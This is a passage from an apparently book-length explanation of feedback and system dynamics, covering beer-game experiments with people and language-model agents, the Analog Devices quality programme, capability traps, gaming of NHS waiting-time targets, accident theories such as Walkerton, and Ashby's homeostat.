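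A second group of 44 students played with every stock in the chain visible on screen, which was supposed to stop them underweighting the supply line. They still underweighted it, but the extra information reduced the swings in orders, mainly for the players furthest from the customer, perhaps because they could anticipate problems.

### Whether practice helps

Most of Sterman's players played only once. In its strongest form, his idea of *misperceptions of feedback* implies that people can't learn to control a system with long delays. Fu and Gonzalez object in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* that air-traffic controllers and other experts manage complex systems well. In their experiment, 20 people each played the distributor in 20 games of 52 weeks, making 1,040 decisions per person.

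The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth. Demand rose and fell several times in each game, and the changes came up to two weeks earlier or later each time, so the players couldn't memorise a sequence of orders. Half of the players thought aloud in the first, eleventh and twentieth games. Over the 20 games, their mentions of the supply line roughly tripled, and their mentions of future plans rose from almost none to an average of seven per game.

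Fu and Gonzalez then gave another 20 people a screen that left out the costs, stocks and orders that didn't matter for the distributor's decision. Their first game cost 218 on average, compared with 372 for the first group. By the twentieth game the average was 86, close to the first group's result. So part of the difficulty was finding the useful figures on the screen.

These players had an easier task than Sterman's. A computer played the other three roles and passed orders on without enlarging them, so the bullwhip effect couldn't reach the distributor. Learning is harder when three other people are also changing how they order, because the same order can have a different result in the next game.

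Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, tested learning in a different task. They asked 122 students to launch a product in a simulated market, setting its price and production capacity each quarter for ten years. New capacity took about a year to build. Buyers recommended the product to others, so sales grew by positive feedback until nearly everyone who wanted it had bought it. Each student was to play five versions, in which the strength of word of mouth and the product's lifetime varied from half to double their normal values.

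The students' average results improved with practice. But the students did much worse in versions with strong feedback, and experience did not narrow this difference. Paich and Sterman had expected players who understood the system to improve most in these difficult versions. Players who had only learned some useful numbers, such as the usual size of the market, would improve by about the same amount in every version, which is closer to what happened.

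The two results are compatible. Fu and Gonzalez's players practised one structure twenty times, while Paich and Sterman's faced a slightly different one on each of five attempts. Real managers are closer to Paich and Sterman's players, since few people launch even five products and each launch takes years.

### Bathtubs, imaginary villages and fisheries

The beer game combines accumulation, delay and other people, so it can't show which of these makes players do badly. In *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested accumulation by itself, using a task with no forecasting or delivery delays. They gave MIT business students graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in it over time. The students scored about three-quarters of the marks when the inflow jumped between two constant values, but only about half when it rose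 and fell in straight lines.

Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman followed this up in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009). Their task showed how many people entered and left a department store each minute. More than nine in ten MIT graduate students found the minute when the most people entered. Fewer than half found the minute when the most people were inside, and about a third found when the fewest were.

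For example, suppose 10, 14, 9 and 5 people enter an empty shop in four successive minutes, while 4, 6, 8 and 9 leave.

| Minute | Enter | Leave | Inside at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The second minute has the most arrivals and the largest net increase, but the shop is fullest at the end of the third, just before departures overtake arrivals. Many people assume that a stock rises and falls with its inflow, so they choose the second. Cronin and his colleagues found the same error with simpler graphs and more familiar settings, which makes it unlikely that people had just misread the chart. The error would clearly hurt players in the beer game, where a player's stock keeps falling after he has raised his orders. But people who can't draw how the water level in a bathtub changes can still fill one, because they can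 watch the water and turn off the tap.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used much larger simulations, which he described in *The Logic of Failure* (1996). In one, twelve people had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary region in East Africa. Most began by improving medical care and the food supply. The population grew, and after some good years it outgrew its food supply, causing famine. In another simulation, 48 people each ran a small town for ten simulated years, with very different results. The successful participants made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and checked whether their measures had worked.

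Dörner's participants had to discover how the town worked while they were running it, which is closer to a mayor's position than playing a game with printed rules would be. But Dörner's team had invented how the town worked, so a participant who knew a lot about farming could fail because the programmers had made different assumptions. Each person also ran the town only once, so luck and skill are hard to separate.

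A simulation experiment by Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian system dynamicist, showed that people can overinvest in fishing even without competitors. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he gave each of 83 people, most of them professionals in the fishing industry, sole rights to a simulated stock of fish. They had no rivals, so they had every reason to conserve it. They still built fleets that were on average 60 per cent too large, and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below the best level. While a large stock is being fished down, catches are high and more boats seem worth buying, but those boats remain when the catches fall. Competition, a common explanation of overfishing, may still make it worse in real fisheries, where each fisher takes too much because the others will catch whatever he leaves.

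### Language models in the beer game

Large language models, AI systems trained on text, can play the beer game if a program describes the current position in words and prompts them for an order. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a separate copy of one model in each of the four roles. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

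GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had roughly twice the students' costs. Costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' with its successor, GPT-5 mini, and 77 per cent lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both newer models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. When Qwen had a spending limit and selected information from the rest of the chain, its costs were 80 per cent lower than the students'. None of the three models is among the most capable of 2026, so the figures don't show how well the best current systems would do.

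Long and colleagues ran each model through the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same demand and instructions, and found a second result that the averages don't show.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

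A firm that tried GPT-5 mini once could therefore see a cost far below the average or more than double it. For Qwen, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed between games, but the differences grew at each step up the chain and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. It refers to variation in the same player's order when the game is repeated, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to variation in orders within one game. The agent bullwhip appeared even when demand stayed at 4 cases a week, so the agents' own decisions must have started it.

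A common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order, and the games still differed widely, partly because of the feedback loop. An early difference of one case changes a player's stock, which changes the next order, which changes the supplier's stock. If this chain multiplies differences by 1.3 a week, cutting the first one to a tenth of its size only means that later differences reach the same size about nine weeks later. Repeated sampling also can't help if the model's most common answer is an overreaction.

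Two other remedies worked better. The first was a budget that kept an agent's total spending below twice the total customer demand, which stopped it from placing huge orders after running out of beer. With it, the variation between Qwen's games fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average cost. The average cost fell by 22 per cent, although in an earlier comparison in the same paper a budget saved Qwen only 3 per cent. A designer has to know roughly what demand will be, because too tight a limit would stop the agent from meeting a real increase.

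The second remedy was further training. The researchers simulated many games with random demand, compared their costs, and adjusted the model so that it more often made the decisions that had led to lower costs. They trained one model on all four roles, and a copy of it then played each role using only local information. The last row of the table shows the result. The chain did worse than with no training when they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone.

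Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback on the costs of the whole chain, but their results allow another explanation. The version of the shared training that worked best scored each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it, much as the separate training did. The advantage of shared training may therefore have come from pooling the experience of four roles in one model, which would let the factory's agent learn from what happens to a retailer.

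### One strong agent among weaker ones

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varied the ability of the agents in a chain. It used two pairs of models, DeepSeek-V3 with the stronger reasoner DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. Some chains had four weak agents, some had four strong ones, and some had three weak agents and one strong one, which was tried in each of the four positions. Every arrangement played 32 games of 20 weeks, with Croson and Donohue's known demand of 0 to 8 cases.

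The bullwhip effect appeared in every arrangement. A strong agent in the retailer's position helped a little. In any of the other three positions, it lowered its own costs but raised the whole chain's, and orders became more variable than with four weak agents. Four strong agents did better than four weak ones. The agents also gave too little weight to the supply line, as people do. Jiang and colleagues argue that a stronger reasoner applied its ability to misleading local information.

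They also describe the agents as self-interested, but they had told each agent to minimise its own cost. The bonus for Croson and Donohue's students depended on the whole team's cost. The finding about one strong agent therefore shows what can happen when a capable player pursues a local goal, and the result might change if all four agents were trying to minimise the whole chain's cost.

Letting the AI agents see one another's stocks reduced the variation in orders in every arrangement. Results with people are less consistent. Jiang and colleagues cite a repetition of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities, where sharing information had a statistically significant effect at only one. Long and colleagues found that showing AI agents the stock and supply-line figures often made the bullwhip effect worse, while showing them current customer demand cut costs for all the models they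 tested. The two AI experiments used different models, demand patterns and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### The same structure with different players

The bullwhip effect has appeared in the beer game with students, executives, logistics professionals and several families of language model. It persists when the players are replaced, as expected of a structural failure, but the structure doesn't make it inevitable. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple fixed rule that set its target stock from recent demand and subtracted what was already on order. The rule produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same supply chain where the much more sophisticated language models produced one.

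Players also differ widely in how much they lose. MIT News reported team costs of $684, $774, $1,398, $1,417, $2,599 and $2,665 from a 2012 session for executives. Their standard deviation is about half their average, close to the spread across identical games played by GPT-5 mini or Llama. Human teams are therefore not obviously more reliable than untrained agents, although the executives were different people, while the agents in each set of games were copies of one model.

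The cycle in the worked example comes from the player's error and the long delivery delay together. Suppose the forgetful player's supplier delivers after one week instead of three. Each order arrives before he places the next, so he has no outstanding orders to forget. His stock goes from 8 cases to 11, then to 12, and stays there, even though he uses the same mistaken rule. With the three-week wait, he could avoid the cycle by counting the cases he has ordered but not yet received.

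A firm can therefore try either remedy, and which is cheaper depends on the case. Software that subtracts goods already on order from the next order is simple to install, but it works less well when the missing information lies outside the firm. Sterman found it hard to believe that real managers forget their own orders, and suggested that in many industries the supply line is spread among competitors. A developer knows how many offices he is building, but may have little idea how many his rivals have started. Even if every developer counted his own supply line in full, the city could still end up with too many offices.

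## Field records: organisations, targets and accidents

An experimenter can run the beer game once with a long delay and once with a short one, but nobody can do this with a real firm. Researchers who study organisations have to use accounts, interviews and statistics to infer which feedback loops may have produced the events they describe. In a good case record they can see a mechanism operating, but they can't tell how common it is elsewhere or what would have happened without it.

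### A quality programme that worked

In 1987 Analog Devices, an American maker of integrated circuits, began a total quality management programme. Teams of employees looked for the cause of the worst defect in a process, tried a remedy, checked the result and went on to the next defect. By July 1990 the company had cut defects in the products it shipped from 500 per million to 50. Its yield, the share of chips that worked, had risen from 26 to 51 per cent, and manufacturing took 8 weeks instead of 15. But operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990. The share price fell from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990, and Analog laid off nearly 12 per cent of its workforce, the first layoffs in its history.

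Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1994), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, concluded that the success of Analog's quality programme had caused much of the company's trouble. They rejected the explanation that the programme had failed, because quality rose. They also rejected the recession in the semiconductor industry as an explanation, because Analog did worse than the rest of the industry in both revenue growth and profit.

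Art Schneiderman, whom Analog hired to lead the programme, had found that defects tend to fall by a constant fraction each month. That fraction is the improvement from each round of testing multiplied by the number of rounds a month. A team working on one machine can try a remedy and see the result within days, but a team trying to speed up product development may wait months for a single result. Judging by Analog's data, manufacturing defects would halve in less than a year, while problems in product development would take more than three years to halve. If the half-lives were 9 and 36 months, three years of effort would reduce manufacturing defects to a sixteenth of their original level and product development problems to half.

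Managers gave most of their help to the areas that showed results, which widened this difference through positive feedback. Manufacturing capacity roughly doubled, but Analog did not bring out new products fast enough to use it. A firm can avoid layoffs only if its productivity growth is no higher than its sales growth plus the rate at which staff leave. During Analog's boom years, when sales grew by 27 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent of staff left each year, it could have absorbed productivity growth of 40 per cent or more. By the late 1980s, sales were growing by less than 10 per cent and hardly anyone was leaving.

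Analog made matters worse by setting prices at production cost plus a customary markup. Production costs fell by about 16 per cent per unit between 1985 and 1989. Prices fell by about 17 per cent, but indirect costs such as research, sales and management fell by only 9 per cent. A chip with costs in roughly Analog's proportions might sell for $21.50, cost $10 to make and carry $8.70 in indirect costs. After these changes it would sell for $17.85, cost $8.40 to make and carry $7.92 in indirect costs. Its profit would fall from $2.80 to $1.53, or by 45 per cent, as Analog's did.

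Lower profits depressed the share price, which put pressure on management to cut costs and lay people off. The layoffs then damaged the quality programme. Schneiderman recalled that "people didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." Hewlett-Packard ranked Analog first among its suppliers in 1989 but later put it second on a list of its ten worst.

Sterman and colleagues tested this account with a simulation of the whole firm. Without the quality programme, the simulated company did far worse, because its rivals improved anyway and took its customers. A promise of no layoffs kept morale higher but deepened the financial crisis in the short run. The company remained in crisis even when layoffs were simulated as having no effect on morale. But raising the markup by 5 per cent in 1988–89 let the firm avoid layoffs.

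The interviews and accounts establish that prices, layoffs and the stalled programme followed one another as described. The simulated alternatives are less certain because they depend on assumptions, made without numerical data, about how quickly rivals would improve and how layoffs affect commitment. The model fitted twelve historical series fairly well, but as the two railways showed, a good fit does not prove that a model has the right feedback loops. The model also produced a second wave of quality work around 1992 before the researchers knew that one had begun, which is better evidence that its loops are right.

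### The capability trap

Many companies never get as far as Analog did. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies to explain why most improvement programmes achieve little even when their methods work. Managers whose plant misses its targets can get people to work harder or give them time for maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. The first option raises output immediately, while the second usually lowers it at first.

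Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 35 on production at one unit an hour and 5 on upkeep. Half of its productivity is permanent. The other half fades by 5 per cent a month unless the team restores it, which takes exactly 5 hours of upkeep a week. The table shows weekly output if the team keeps this division, stops upkeep or doubles it.

| Month | 5 hours of upkeep | No upkeep | 10 hours of upkeep |
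|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| 12 | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| 24 | 35 | 26 | 41 |

A manager who judges the change after three months will stop the upkeep. When output later falls below target, the team has even less time for upkeep, so capability falls further. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. The positive feedback loop behind it can also raise capability, since a team that easily meets its targets has time for more improvement. Each shortcut also uses up the time the team would need to stop taking shortcuts, which was not the case in the earlier example of fixes that fail.

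Managers often fail to notice the trap because their experience seems to confirm a different explanation. Suppose they think the staff are lazy and demand six more hours' worth of work a week from each person. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that each person had been holding back six hours of effort a week rather than two. When capability declines months later, the managers blame laziness again. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, the same researchers' study of one firm's attempts to improve two processes, calls this a *self-confirming attribution error*. Engineers in the firms the researchers studied made the error worse by hiding their problems. At one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars'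 club".

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which players could see planned maintenance raise costs before it lowered them. Plants that adopted the resulting programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent. At 23 comparable plants without it, costs rose by 7 per cent. Such comparisons between sites are rare, but plants with more capable or willing managers may have been more likely to take part, so some of the difference may not be due to the programme.

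British Petroleum's refinery at Lima, Ohio, used the same game from 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, as players had learned to expect. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the refinery from burning off butane. The team did it in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

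In that case, lack of time or permission must have mattered more than lack of knowledge, which supports the idea of the capability trap. But Du Pont and Lima are both successes that Repenning and Sterman chose to report, and many of the Lima figures came from people involved in the programme. Work by others, including *The Capability Trap* (2017), applies the idea to child protection, American health care and the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. An explanation that fits so many failures needs a test it could fail, such as whether upkeep fell before performance did.

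### Waiting times and Goodhart's law

At Analog, the quality figures were accurate but did not capture everything the company needed. When people's jobs depend on a figure, it may also stop being accurate. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson from attempts to control inflation by setting money supply targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes his law that a regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". A target is usually a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing wanted. Under pressure, people may improve the proxy by falsifying it or by neglecting something it leaves out. Either way, the sensor error from the earlier feedback equation grows.

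In 2001 the government began giving each public health care organisation in England a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it.

Reported waits in England fell sharply. The share of patients spending more than four hours in an accident and emergency department dropped from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using these departments. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while 10 per cent of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland had waited that long. A general change in medicine is therefore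 unlikely to explain England's improvement.

Inspectors, auditors and doctors used different methods to find several kinds of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found records with a sudden peak at eight minutes, and evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than half.

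Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations during the period when waits counted towards the rating. Inspectors found patients waiting in ambulances outside emergency departments, because their waiting time was not counted until they went in. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital organisations had wrongly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At one hospital, the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

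Patient surveys suggest that waits in emergency departments did shorten, but by less than hospitals reported. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05, while the official share rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004/05. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly and patients can misremember. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as saying there is no doubt that the system reduced waiting times.

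Bevan and Hood were more cautious, because nobody systematically audited the figures. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined, but these studies covered different targets, so their results can't be combined into a national rate. Nobody could add up the harm in areas without targets either. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood recommended independent audits, face-to-face inspection and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check and when. These measures would give the government a second source of information, with different sources of error.

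### The bullwhip effect outside the laboratory

Case studies have found the bullwhip effect in the supply chains for pasta, soup, frozen dinners and toys. They can't show how common it is, because researchers are more likely to write about companies that have it. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, 2007) looked at statistics for whole American industries instead. They counted an industry as having the effect if the goods flowing into it had a greater variance than its sales. Wholesale industries had it, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

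Much of the difference came from seasonal swings in demand. A toy shop that sells most of its stock in December can spread its orders over the autumn, so they vary less than its sales. In Cachon and colleagues' data, 39 of 75 industries amplified demand when seasonal swings were included, and 61 did when they were removed. The lower count is more relevant to a factory that has to meet all its customers' orders, but the higher count is a better comparison with the beer game, in which players get no warning of the change in demand.

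Industry totals can also hide swings at individual firms. Suppose two shops each sell 4 cases a week and order 8 cases every other week, one in odd weeks and the other in even weeks. Each shop's orders swing between 0 and 8, but their combined orders stay at 8. Waller, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail*, cite theoretical work suggesting that such aggregation tends to hide the bullwhip effect in retail, and set out to test this with weekly data on individual products.

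*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008. About 65 per cent showed the bullwhip effect. The variance of the average company's orders was 15.8 per cent greater than the variance of its demand. Four such companies in a row would raise the variance by about 80 per cent, and the typical size of the swings by about a third. In Sterman's beer game, the peak increase in the factory's orders was seven times the increase in customer demand. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because quarterly accounts smooth out weekly swings, but orders seem to swing much less in real supply chains than in the game.

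A company that amplifies demand isn't necessarily making a mistake. Bray and Mendelson showed mathematically that amplification can be the cheapest policy when shortages or surpluses of stock are expensive compared with changing the rate of production. About 30 per cent of the amplification came from changes in demand that managers could foresee more than nine months ahead, which doesn't fit well with the panicked ordering seen in the beer game. These data confirm that amplification is common, but they don't show how much of it comes from people forgetting their supply line.

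### Accidents that no single failure explains

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They inferred from another instrument that the system was too full of water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

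The sociologist Charles Perrow made this accident the starting point of *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are a normal, though rare, result of how certain systems are built. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, for example because one pipe serves two purposes. It has *tight coupling* if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow put nuclear plants high on both scales. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem with one course rarely disrupts the rest of the university, while a dam is tightly coupled but comparatively simple.

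He also thought that systems high on both scales need two conflicting kinds of authority. People on the spot must be free to use their own judgement when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and exact obedience. Adding a safety device may not make such a system safer, because the device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied how a system's safety changes over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described an organisation as moving within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary, and usually nobody knows exactly where that boundary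 lies.

Extra safeguards can make the boundary harder to see. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, so all three fail together once in a million. If two lapse, the risk rises to one in a hundred, but the crew still has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 dangerous situations without an accident, with no sign that they have lost almost all of their protection. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the bridge had no indicator to show the captain whether they were shut. Rasmussen pointed out that the people in charge of ship design, loading, scheduling and the harbour had each made decisions that seemed sensible locally, but none could see how those decisions would combine.

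### Walkerton as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used ideas from cybernetics to develop a method of accident analysis in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Her model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nobody enforces a limit that would have prevented it, even if no part has broken. For each regulator, from a valve operator to a government, the analyst asks what limit it should enforce, what actions it can take, what it believes about the system and what feedback it gets.

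Leveson and her colleagues applied the model to the May 2000 contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well, probably on 12 May, and the operators did not add enough chlorine to kill them. Seven people died and about 2,300 became ill. The table lists the main failures of control that a public inquiry under the judge Dennis O'Connor found.

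| Regulator | Task | What it knew or believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well operators | Keep enough chlorine in the water | Thought the untreated water was safe and drank it themselves | Added too little chlorine and invented readings |
| Private laboratory | Test samples | Found contamination on 17 May | Told only the town's utility |
| Local health unit | Warn the public | Heard of illness by 19 May, but the utility assured it that the water was fine | Told people to boil their water on 21 May |
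| Environment ministry | Inspect and set conditions | Had found too little chlorine in 1998 | Did not follow up or require a continuous monitor at the well |
| Provincial government | Fund and regulate the system | Had received warnings about the risks of budget cuts | Cut the ministry's staff by over 30 per cent and put laboratories under no legal duty to report contamination to the authorities |

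Most of these weaknesses had existed for years without causing an outbreak, as one would expect from Rasmussen's account. The false chlorine records also acted as a faulty sensor, making unsafe water look safe to the ministry.

The lack of monitoring mattered more here than the delay in reporting. O'Connor found that if the utility had reported the bad samples promptly, the warning would have come about two days earlier and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. Most of the victims would still have fallen ill, because they had already drunk the water. A continuous chlorine monitor at the well would have prevented the outbreak by sounding an alarm and shutting off the pump before the water reached the town.

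The operators lied before and during the outbreak, so not everyone in this case meant well. Leveson's approach does not excuse them, but it also requires an explanation of why their lies were enough to defeat the whole system. Replacing the operators would have removed one cause, but the well would still have lacked a monitor and the laboratory would still have had no duty to alert the health unit. However, many Ontario towns had the same ministry, budget cuts and reporting rules but no such outbreak. The structure allowed the disaster but did not make it inevitable, and one case can't show how much the structure raised the risk.

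### Measurement and hindsight

Perrow admitted that he had rated systems for complexity and coupling by judgement, because nobody had a reliable way to measure either. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, made this a central objection in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). If an investigator decides that a plant was complex and tightly coupled only after it has had an accident, the theory can't be proved wrong. Hopkins also argued that the theory covers very few accidents. Perrow himself attributed Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to more ordinary failures.

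Frederick Wolf (2001) answered part of the first objection by measuring the complexity of American oil refineries and comparing it with their records of accidents and hazardous releases. The more complex refineries had more of both, as Perrow's theory predicts. But a larger refinery also has more parts that can break, so this result doesn't show whether the difference came from surprising interactions or simply from the number of parts.

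Researchers at Berkeley raised a different difficulty by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had good safety records despite being complex and tightly coupled. They attributed this to constant training, spare capacity and a culture that lets junior staff take charge in an emergency. Such organisations seemed to have resolved Perrow's dilemma about authority.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two positions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of American nuclear forces for near-accidents. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the alarm to sound as the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan had expected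 the records to support the Berkeley group's position, but found that they fitted Perrow's better. Even so, no weapon exploded, and the officer was the kind of alert employee the Berkeley researchers had in mind.

Hindsight is a problem for all three accident models. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events, and those who knew the outcome thought it had been more predictable than did those who didn't know it. An investigator who knows that a ferry sank can usually find years of small departures from the rules, but ferries that never sank may have just as many. Rasmussen accepted that people at work constantly depart from written procedures, so he advised investigators not to treat each departure as a cause. In Leveson's method, the analyst establishes what each person knew at the time, which reduces the problem somewhat.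 But the analyst still knows the outcome when deciding which people and limits to include.

Analysts can avoid hindsight by using the models before anything goes wrong. Leveson developed a version of her method for this purpose, and engineers applied it to an American missile defence system before the system went into service. They found so many ways the system might launch a missile by accident that the agency responsible spent six months fixing them. The method can therefore find hazards that earlier reviews missed. To learn whether it predicts accidents, researchers would have to record its warnings for many systems and see which systems later failed.

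## Regulators that change themselves: theory and flight experience

The weaknesses at Walkerton lasted for years because nobody changed the rules that the regulators followed. Some regulators can change their own rules. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its parameters, such as its gain, while it runs, and a *self-modifying* program can rewrite its own instructions. Either might correct a badly chosen gain even if no person notices the problem. But the part that makes the changes is also a regulator, so its measurements can be late or wrong too.

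### Whether a machine can change its own rule

Ashby noted in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) that many people had denied that a machine could obey fixed laws and still reorganise itself. He later concluded, in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), that strictly speaking no isolated machine organises itself.

Ashby defined a machine's organisation as the rule f that takes each state s to the next state, f(s). Since f gives the successor of every state, no state can alter f. If the rule appears to change, the observer must have missed a cause outside the machine or left out a variable when describing its state.

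Suppose a hotel fits a shower valve that halves its own gain after every overshoot. A guest who records only the temperature sees the valve remove half of a 4-degree error on Monday and a quarter of it on Tuesday, and concludes that the rule has changed. An engineer who records both the temperature and the gain finds that the same rule determines the next value of each on both days. If a plumber had turned the gain down, the change would have come from outside the valve. *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes a passage in which Ashby allowed that a machine can look self-organising when it is coupled to a second machine, but then the organising happens within the larger whole. The physicist Heinz von Foerster similarly argued that organisms organise themselves only together with their environments, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*.

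A self-modifying program fits this account because its instructions sit in the computer's memory and are therefore part of the state. The processor follows a fixed rule, which is to fetch the next instruction and carry it out. When the program overwrites an instruction, it changes the memory but not this rule. The program's first version, the processor and the later inputs therefore determine everything the program becomes.

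Even so, a fixed underlying rule places almost no limit on how much the behaviour can change, because a general-purpose processor can run any program that fits in memory. Nor does a fixed rule make the behaviour predictable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. An isolated program can also improve, for example by playing thousands of games of checkers against itself. Ashby could reply that the starting state already contained the rules of checkers and the definition of a win, but the program would still play better than before.

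Ashby's argument is most useful as a reason to look for the part of a system that stays fixed. In the checkers program, that part is the definition of a win. If a program can also rewrite that definition, we cannot tell from the argument whether the program will do so.

### The homeostat

Ashby's theory of adaptation used two loops. The fast loop acts on the environment. The slow loop monitors what he called *essential variables*, such as body temperature, which must stay within bounds for the system to survive. When one of them leaves its bounds, the slow loop keeps resetting the fast loop's parameters until the variables stay within bounds. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

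Ashby built such a regulator, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the electric currents in all four. While a magnet stayed near the centre, its unit's settings stayed the same. If the magnet swung too far, a rotary switch moved to another of its 25 positions, which set new connection strengths taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, the magnets swung to their limits and the switches kept stepping until they reached a combination that held the magnets steady again. In an introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper, Jeffrey Goldstein stresses that the reorganisation came from this random resetting by the upper level and not from an innate tendency of the machine to change.

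An ultrastable valve could recover if a plumber crossed the hot and cold pipes. Suppose it normally corrects half of each deviation, so an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. Once the pipes are crossed, each correction adds half of the deviation instead, and the error grows to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1 degrees, which takes the water above 43 degrees and outside the safety inspector's range. The slow loop then picks a new gain at random from −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Either negative gain makes the error shrink, so the valve needs two picks on average. It has no information about the plumbing, but the slow loop keeps replacing the gain until one works. Ashby described this as selection, and Principia Cybernetica Web quotes his claim that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium.

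The slow loop has to wait long enough for each setting to show its effect. If it switches to another setting before the water has had time to return to the safe range, it will discard settings that would have worked.

### Why random resetting takes so long

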